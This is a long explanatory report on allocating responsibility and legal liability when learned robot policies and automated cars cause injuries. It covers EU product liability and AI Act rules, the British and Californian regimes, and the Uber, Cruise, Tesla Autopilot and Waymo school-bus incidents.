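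Shapley values, which the SHAP method uses to score parts of an image, can also produce shares that add up to 1. For the warehouse, an investigator lists every possible order of the three acts and counts how often each act completes the conditions for a collision. The update does so in four of the six orders and each lifting in one, so the update's share is two-thirds and each lifting's is one-sixth.

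| Act | Degree of responsibility | Causal contribution κ | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Manager's lifting | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Assistant's lifting | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 |

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that a degree of responsibility allows comparisons between incidents, while a Shapley share compares the parties within one incident. Investigators who want to know which act to prevent next time don't need numbers that add up to 1. Even when the purpose is compensation, parties with equal numbers may pay different amounts. Chockler and Halpern point out that American law sometimes lets an injured person recover the full amount from one of several wrongdoers.

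Hu and colleagues have not tested their scheme on an accident. Their experiments showed that software could often predict an AI agent's failure from the early steps of its run. In an example with a web-browsing agent, they matched warning signs to the obligations of the developer and the platform operator, but did not calculate anyone's share of responsibility.

### Value judgements in the calculation

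Somebody has to decide who counts as a party. The remote assistant works for the supplier, so an investigator could count them as one party. The site manager's Shapley share would then fall from 1/6 to 0, because the supplier's update and the assistant's permission were enough to cause the collision without the manager. But the manager's degree of responsibility would stay at 1/2.

The investigator must also decide what would have happened in place of each act. Without the update, the robot might have kept version 6, or the supplier might have released a better version 7. Hu and colleagues would "neutralise" a party's decisions while keeping its role, which could mean imagining a more careful manager or one who made no decision.

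In Audita, the list of duties affects the causal grades as well as the findings of fault, because a failure to act counts as a possible cause only if a duty required the action. The remote assistant received no alert and did not stop the robot. If the assistant's duty was only to respond to alerts, not stopping the robot does not count as a possible cause. If the duty was to watch the whole trip and stop the robot whenever someone was in danger, not stopping it is a cause with degree 1, provided a stop would have prevented the collision.

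Hu and colleagues make some of these judgements explicit. They score each party separately on dimensions such as law, professional practice and ethics, then combine the scores using weights. Suppose a supplier scores 0.2 for law and 0.8 for practice. With equal weights its responsibility is 0.5, but if law has a weight of 0.8 and practice 0.2, it is 0.32. Hu and colleagues leave the weights to whoever governs the field, and argue that publishing them lets people see and contest the values behind a result.

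The choice of causal model can determine who is accountable. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, consider a drone that crashes in bad weather. In a model where the pilot decides freely whether to fly, the pilot is accountable. In a military model, a commander consults meteorologists and orders the take-off. The pilot is still responsible for carrying out the flight, but the commander is accountable for it. Kacianka and colleagues call such modelling highly subjective. They recommend drawing the model while designing the system, because the model also shows which events the system needs to log.

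A degree of responsibility of 1/2 therefore means little to a court or an insurer without the duties, parties and comparisons used to calculate it. Du and Chen say that a verdict must come with its standard of duty. They offer Audita's verdicts as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators, who would still have to decide who is liable and for how much.

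## Legal rules that do not depend on explaining the network

A court hearing the injured worker's claim will ask whether she has proved what the law requires, rather than calculate a degree of responsibility. That proof usually concerns how the robot or a person behaved, so she may win even if the network remains unexplained.

### What an injured person normally has to prove

In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant took less care than the law demands, and that this fault caused her damage. An opaque network makes the supplier's fault especially hard to prove. The supplier can say that it ran every test a careful firm would have run, and the worker cannot identify the mistake that made version 7 fail to brake. The site manager's mistake is easier to see, but the worker may struggle to prove that this mistake caused her injury, because the remote assistant had also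 lifted slow mode.

The law can make a claimant's task easier in several ways. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove fault. Under a presumption, the court treats a fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it. A duty to disclose evidence gives her access to records that only the defendant holds. The law can also name a responsible party in advance, so she does not have to work out which of several firms to sue.

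Many countries go further for injuries at work. Workers' compensation pays medical bills and part of the lost wages if the injury arose from the job, whoever was at fault. The warehouse worker could receive this money without anyone examining the robot. In return, she often cannot sue her employer, and the compensation tends to be less than a court would award. She can usually still sue the robot's supplier.

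### Strict liability for defective robots

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product, including software, injures someone. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its robot is still liable for the robot.

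The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable presumptions or disclosure duty. If a robot sold in 2025 received a faulty update in 2027, the worker could argue that the update is itself a product that reached the market after the change, but the text of the new rules does not settle this.

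A directive takes effect through national law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary legislation. If a state is late, the worker generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Her lawyer therefore has to check the national statute. These statutes should be very similar, because states may not adopt stricter or milder rules unless the directive allows it.

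Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test concerns what the robot does, so if people may expect a robot in a shared aisle to brake for them, a failure to brake can be a defect whatever happened inside the network. The worker must then show that the defect caused her injury, which is often easier, since a robot that had stopped would not have hit her. When deciding whether the robot is defective, the court also considers the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

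The worker still has the burden of proof, but several presumptions can help her.

| What the court presumes | What has to be established | Possible example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The supplier failed to disclose relevant evidence | The supplier withholds its braking tests |
| A defect | The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot's control system allows an unsafe change of settings |
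| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The robot drives into a worker in plain view |
| A causal link | The robot is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A robot that brakes badly hits someone |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or link is likely | Nobody can explain why version 7 did not brake |

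The last presumption matters most for learned policies. According to the directive's preamble, a court can accept that proof is excessively difficult without requiring the claimant to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to prove. But the claimant still has to show that a defect or a causal link is "likely", so the value of the presumption depends on how courts interpret "likely". In Ireland, a civil claimant already wins by showing that a fact is more likely than not, so the presumption adds little unless courts read "likely" as a lower standard. In Germany, the judge normally has to be convinced that the fact is true, so the presumption could help claimants there much more.

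The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions, but an unexplained network makes this harder because the supplier cannot point to a harmless reason for the robot's failure to brake. The supplier might still succeed by using the robot's log to show, for instance, that the worker stepped out too late for any robot to have stopped.

Even if running versions 6 and 7 on the same images showed that version 6 would have braked, the worker would have to argue that people were entitled to expect the same of version 7. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one, including a better update, came before or after it.

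### Evidence, updates and defences

To obtain the supplier's evidence, the worker first has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the supplier to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the supplier to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help with robot logs like those the exoskeleton investigators found hard to read.

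The duty to disclose covers only evidence the supplier has. If the robot overwrote its camera images within minutes, there may be nothing to disclose. The preamble closes part of this gap. If a robot lacks the equipment for logging that the law requires, this counts as a breach of a safety rule, and the robot is presumed defective.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence would help the supplier of a learning robot, but the directive removes it if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A change is within the manufacturer's control if it made the change itself, or authorised or consented to someone else making it. Being able to supply updates also counts as control.

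A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. So if the warehouse retrained the robot itself, an authorisation record could settle who pays by showing whether the supplier had agreed.

The supplier could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The network's opacity is not enough to establish this defence. The defect is the failure to brake, and a test in a similar aisle might have revealed it even if no one could explain the result. The defence would be stronger if the robot failed only in a rare combination of circumstances. Member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions, and Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products under the old directive.

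The directive does not let the supplier reduce what it owes the worker because of a third party's conduct, such as the site manager's permission. The worker's own fault, however, can reduce her compensation. If several manufacturers are liable, she can recover the full amount from any of them without proving each one's share. They can then divide the cost among themselves.

She also does not need to trace the whole supply chain. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists, a warehousing or shipping firm may be liable. If she cannot identify any of these parties, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

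These rules work well for compensating injured people and help to identify a firm that must answer for the harm. They are less effective as a deterrent, since an insurer may pay, and the site manager's employer is usually not liable under them. Disclosure may give the worker some reasons, but a supplier can compensate her without changing the policy on its other robots. States must publish their higher courts' final judgments, and these could warn other operators, but a private settlement produces no judgment.

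The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under the proposal, courts would in some cases have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, though some papers still cite it as pending law. A claim that the site was careless therefore depends on ordinary national rules.

### Which robots are high-risk under the AI Act

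The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, reserves most of its safety duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and operating in the physical world is not one of them. Papers on robots sometimes misstate this. Qin and colleagues, in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, describe autonomous systems in physical environments as high-risk under "Annex III, Category 1", but that entry covers biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces.

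A robot's software is high-risk under Annex III if it has a listed use, such as evaluating employees. Otherwise, it is high-risk only if it meets both conditions in Article 6(1). The software must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an independent body to assess the product.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. The amended definition covers software whose failure would endanger people, but not software used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience. The warehouse robot's policy controls when it brakes, so the supplier could not avoid the definition by marketing the policy as a tool for faster deliveries.

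The second condition depends on the Machinery Regulation. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, independent assessment is compulsory for six categories of machinery. One covers safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. Another covers machines with such systems built in. A policy that keeps learning while in use and controls the brakes fits this description. It is less clear whether a policy with fixed weights is "self-evolving" if the supplier replaces it every few months. If a separate scanner performs the safety function and the policy only steers, the robot may fall outside both categories.

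Since the 2026 amendments, most of the AI Act does not apply to warehouse robots, even high-risk ones. The amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I for which only the classification rule, an article on real-world testing and some final provisions apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, describes this change as a late proposal that long remained contentious. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

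| Robot | Where its high-risk AI rules are | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot with a self-evolving policy that controls braking | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them | By 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot that needs independent assessment as a medical device | AI Act | From 2 August 2028 |
| Robot whose software also evaluates workers | AI Act, for the evaluation software | From 2 December 2027 |

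The AI Act also exempts models already on sale when its rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. If a surgical robot's policy is regularly retrained, someone will have to decide which updates count as significant changes.

### What the AI Act requires

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that providers must design high-risk systems to generate logs automatically and allow human oversight and intervention. It gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the amendments have postponed it. Under the Act, both the provider and the firm using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

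Under the Act, the logs have to help identify risks and support monitoring. Only logs for remote biometric identification have to identify the people who checked a result, so a surgical robot's log could comply without naming the person who approved a movement.

The firm using the system must appoint people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. This helps to identify who was supervising and may prevent some injuries. But pointing to a supervisor who had no time to react does not explain what happened, and appointing a supervisor does not compensate anyone who is injured.

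Providers must also report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property among these. The deadline is 10 days for a death, two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days in other cases. Under the Act, a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident is enough to require a report, even without a full explanation. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

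This duty helps prevent further harm, since an authority can warn others while investigators are still working. Its main weakness is that it mostly excludes near misses. If a robot fails to brake and the worker jumps clear, the provider need not report it, even though the same fault could kill someone the next day. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also recommend keeping records of approvals and oversight along with the technical logs, so that investigators can see whether managers' decisions contributed.

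The Act's right to an explanation offers little to someone injured by a robot. It applies when a firm uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly affects a person, such as rejecting a job applicant. A warehouse robot's failure to brake is not such a decision. Where the right does apply, the firm has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to give a causal explanation of the network.

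For machinery, the Commission must carry over the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, provider logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list in the amending regulation omits the right to an explanation and the duty of the firm using the system to appoint trained overseers. The promised AI rules might not require supervision in the warehouse, though workplace safety law may still do so.

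### Logs and safety duties for machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, well before the new AI requirements are due. Its existing rules require two kinds of log. One traces interventions in the machine and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and must remain available for five years after each upload. The other, for machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, records data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems. The manufacturer must ensure these data are kept for one year.

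Keeping the data on a robot's decision for a year may not be long enough for an injured person. Under the Product Liability Directive, she normally has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the liable firm. The data could lawfully be deleted before she sues.

The regulation requires both logs "exclusively" so that manufacturers can show a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine complies with the safety rules. This provision gives the worker no right to read them. It is unclear whether "exclusively" would also prevent a court from ordering their disclosure in a product liability case, or only limits the purpose for which manufacturers must create them.

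The regulation does not define "data on the safety-related decision-making process" in any detail. A manufacturer might record only a learned policy's inputs and commands.

A separate provision requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any modification, legitimate or not, to its installed software or configuration. For the warehouse robot, this evidence should at least show that version 7 had replaced version 6. It might also show that someone had lifted slow mode, if that counts as a change of configuration. The provision does not require the evidence to name the person responsible.

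The regulation also requires the control system to prevent operators, and the machine itself, from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. The supplier let a site manager lift the speed limit in an aisle where people worked. An inspector could question that design without knowing anything about the policy's weights, and if it breached the regulation, the worker could use the breach to obtain a presumption that the machine was defective.

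For machines that learn, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the hazards it can foresee from how they are intended to evolve. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space, much as Qin and colleagues' gate is meant to do. If existing technology makes an objective impossible to meet, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as it can.

These rules are most useful for prevention. If a machine presents a risk, authorities can require the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it, even if it complies with the safety requirements. The manufacturer must then act on all affected machines it has supplied in the EU. An authority that saw evidence of version 7 failing to brake could order its withdrawal without waiting for interpretability researchers to explain the failure. States must also set penalties, which can include criminal penalties for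 serious breaches.

The regulation does not compensate the worker. It does require some learning machines to tell their operators, where relevant, what they are going to do "and why". But this duty applies to planned actions, before any accident. A written reason from a vision-language-action model might satisfy an operator and still be unfaithful. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* welcomes the regulation as a minimum level of safety, but argues that it does not regulate robots comprehensively.

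### Auditing a robot against these rules

In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) tried to turn such duties into checks that an auditor can carry out. Their case was a robot for cleaning hospital ventilation systems in the EU, controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. They translated requirements on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into audit criteria for the robot's whole life cycle.

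An auditor does not need to explain the network to check whether a supplier assessed a risk or appointed an overseer. But much of the evidence for the robot's safety came from simulation, and good behaviour there does not guarantee good behaviour in a real duct. Lucaj and colleagues conclude that existing audit methods, designed mostly for ordinary software and supervised learning, are insufficient for such robots. They found that audits were more useful when started early in development, while the team could still change the system.

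They also had to deal with overlapping laws and with responsibilities divided among several parties. If their robot counts as machinery, the 2026 amendments move most of its future AI duties out of the Act they audited it against. After that change, the practical checks may remain more useful than the legal references. An audit can help prevent injuries and show who was responsible for each safeguard, but it does not compensate anyone the robot injures.

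### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car must have a company that answers for how the car drives itself before it can be authorised for use on the road. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", may be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software. It must be of good repute and financially sound, and must ensure that the car continues to meet the Act's self-driving test.

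A car passes the test if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A regulator can therefore judge the car by how it drives.

Suppose a car runs a red light while driving itself. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally not guilty of an offence for the way the car drove, but still has other duties, such as taking over when the car properly requests it. The regulator can instead act against the authorised entity, for example by fining it or suspending the car's authorisation. To do so, the regulator needs to establish that the car was driving itself, which the records required by UN Regulation No. 157 would help to show, but not why the network didn't stop the car.

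The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These offences concern what people in the company knew and disclosed, which prosecutors can investigate through ordinary documents. They give companies a reason to report bad test results even when nobody can explain the results.

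To help prevent future incidents, the Act provides for inspectors who investigate past ones without assigning blame or liability. They may still need to find the technical cause before recommending a reliable repair. Suspending a car's authorisation prevents further harm in the meantime, but also removes any benefits the car offers.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to prove a defect. The insurer may have to prove one to recover its money from the software developer, which leaves the problem of explaining the network to two companies with more resources than the pedestrian.

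The British scheme identifies a responsible company, provides sanctions and compensates the victim without a causal explanation. It does not give an injured person the right to learn why the car acted as it did. The scheme is not fully in operation, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027. It covers cars on roads, so it would not help the warehouse worker.

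### California's notices to manufacturers

Police officers normally issue a traffic citation to the driver, but a driverless car has no one to cite. Since 1 July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic rule with its automated system engaged. California treats a company that installs its own automated system in another firm's car as the manufacturer, so a driverless-taxi company that does this receives the notice.

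An officer who issues a notice to an automated-car company has to describe what the car did, such as making a prohibited turn. The company must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for automated cars and can restrict or suspend those permits. Neither step requires an explanation of the network.

A notice carries no fine, so how well it deters violations depends largely on what the department does with it. Several notices for the same mistake could reveal a fault across the fleet and justify a restriction before anyone finds the cause, but a single notice may lead to no visible change. An injured pedestrian can cite the notice as evidence of a traffic violation, but has to seek compensation separately and may never learn why the car made the turn.

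## How four road incidents were resolved

US authorities have had to decide who is accountable for automated cars in several well-known incidents. The four described here differ in how well anyone could explain the car's behaviour and in who faced consequences. Uber was testing a car with a safety driver on board, Cruise and Waymo ran taxis with nobody at the wheel, and a Tesla driver was using a driver-assistance system.

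### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at up to 45 miles per hour. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent more of them. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's log, which stored how the software had labelled each object and where it predicted the object would go.

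| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
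| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the path of the car |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object with no history. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second without warning the driver. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only when that could still prevent a collision. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

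The delay resembles the suppressor in Ko's invented robot, but investigators could learn about it from the design because Uber's engineers had put it there deliberately.

Uber had also set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber ran its own simulation with software from six months after the crash. The new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision. Uber had changed several things by then, so the result does not show which change mattered most.

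The evidence about the safety driver was just as detailed. An inward-facing camera showed that she had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators flagged unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

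Investigators also examined why she was alone in the car. In autumn 2017, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It could check videos from the inward-facing cameras but rarely did, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Its self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB makes findings about safety and does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

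In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver faced a charge of negligent homicide, but pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the woman's family within weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum.

This outcome does not follow from the causal evidence. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Volvo's braking or Uber's later software would probably have done the same. Under the but-for test, the driver's inattention and Uber's design choices could each count as a cause. But the driver had plainly broken a rule against using a phone, which video and streaming records made easy to prove. It is much harder to prove a crime by a company when many employees each made part of the decision.

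The technical explanation was more useful for prevention. Uber removed the braking delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

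Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent identified three errors: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged the car's own position. As a result, the car drove on to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. According to Fortune (2024), the software had labelled the event a side collision. Pulling over can be sensible after a scrape with another car, but here it injured the woman further.

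This explanation was good enough to guide a repair, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month. The sanctions did not depend on the explanation, and most of them concerned what Cruise had told regulators.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it had concluded that the cars were unsafe. In a later statement, Cruise acknowledged that another reason was its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the accident.

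The later penalties were more clearly about disclosure. After California's utilities regulator ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalized, Cruise offered a settlement in January 2024 and eventually paid the regulator $112,500. It also paid $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

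Cruise's staff had the car's video of the dragging by the morning after the accident, so authorities could compare what the company knew with what it reported. To penalise an omission, they had to establish that the dragging had happened and that Cruise knew about it, but not why the software had lost track of the woman.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives. Cruise settled separately with the pedestrian, for between $8 million and $12 million according to press reports.

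Two gaps remained in the record of who did what. The internal investigation reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident, but Fortune reports that it could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. The other gap is that the report on Cruise's dealings with regulators quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those at General Motors, its majority owner, so it could miss decisions made there. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the law firm behind the report had both companies as clients.

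### Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida case concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that could steer and control the car's speed. The driver had to supervise it at all times, so a person was clearly supposed to be in charge.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

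The two sides fought over the car's data for years. Shortly after the crash, the car had sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer that showed the file had been uploaded. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the recovered data showed that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that the system had information about the danger and did too little with it. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and that he alone was to blame.

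The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and failed to warn drivers properly. They said Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep their attention on the road, and gave them too much confidence in it. Jurors could assess these choices from documents, testimony and Tesla's public statements, without having to decide how Autopilot's software had processed each image.

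In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a driver's carelessness would not have reduced what the manufacturer owed the victims.

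Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be certain which evidence decided the case. The data probably helped the plaintiffs, and the dispute over it is unlikely to have helped Tesla's credibility. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after the verdict, for conduct in the case that she called "willful" and "deliberate".

The judge upheld the award on 20 February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending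 in August 2026, and no ruling has appeared since.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Their attorneys general want the appeal court to set the verdict aside or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). That limit would be about $129 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cut the punitive award by roughly a third. Counting the full compensation would raise the limit to $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

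### Waymo and Austin's school buses, 2025–2026

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. During the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's driverless taxis had repeatedly passed such buses. In an email to Waymo titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an official at NHTSA, referred to 19 documented incidents. She asked whether Waymo would stop driving when children were getting on and off buses, as the district had requested.

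In its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then wrongly treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on.

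Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. In the notice, it identifies the internal committee that ordered the fix and the board that decided on the recall, but not who approved the August release.

The incidents continued after the fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes the most informative one, which took place on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus. Nobody was hurt.

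The order of events strongly suggests that the wrong answer contributed, since the car had stopped correctly and moved only after receiving it. But the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The preliminary report does not describe what the assistant could see, so the signals may have been hard to make out in the image. It also does not explain how much weight the software gives to an answer. A replay in which the assistant answers "Yes" would show whether the car would have stayed stopped.

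Even if the assistant's answer was a cause of the incident, the assistant would not necessarily be responsible. Waymo says its software keeps control of the driving, so someone at the company decided that a single "No" could outweigh whatever had made the car stop. Waymo also chose the wording of the question, the images assistants see and the training they receive.

The January incident also shows why correctly explaining one failure may not prevent the next. The recalled fault led a car to drive on because it had misjudged its effect on the bus. Correcting that fault would not have fixed the problem in January, when the car asked a person and received a wrong answer.

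Federal investigations are continuing. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes another incident on 25 March 2026. In November, NHTSA began a formal review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

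That finding shows the fix did not end the problem, but the fault may have become rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, whereas NHTSA had almost a year of driving after the fix to examine. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

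Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the pending final NTSB report would probably take 12 to 24 months.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Explanation of the car's behaviour | Main consequences so far | Most important evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Detailed sequence of labels, predictions and suppressed braking | Conviction of the safety driver, settlement by Uber | In-car video and streaming records |
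| Cruise | Three errors of detection and location | Suspended permits, fines, dismissals, settlement | Video of the dragging, compared with Cruise's reports |
| Benavides | Autopilot had detected the hazards | Damages against Tesla, under appeal | Probably the car's data and evidence about design and warnings |
| Waymo | Waymo's account of the first fault, later incidents still unexplained | Citations, a recall and continuing investigations | Bus cameras, software history and the assistant's answer |

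Uber's case has the most complete explanation of the four, yet Uber was not prosecuted. Cruise and Tesla faced much heavier consequences because of what people in the companies had disclosed, designed or advertised. Explanations mattered more for repairs than for judging the companies. Engineers at Uber, Cruise and Waymo all used them to decide what to change.

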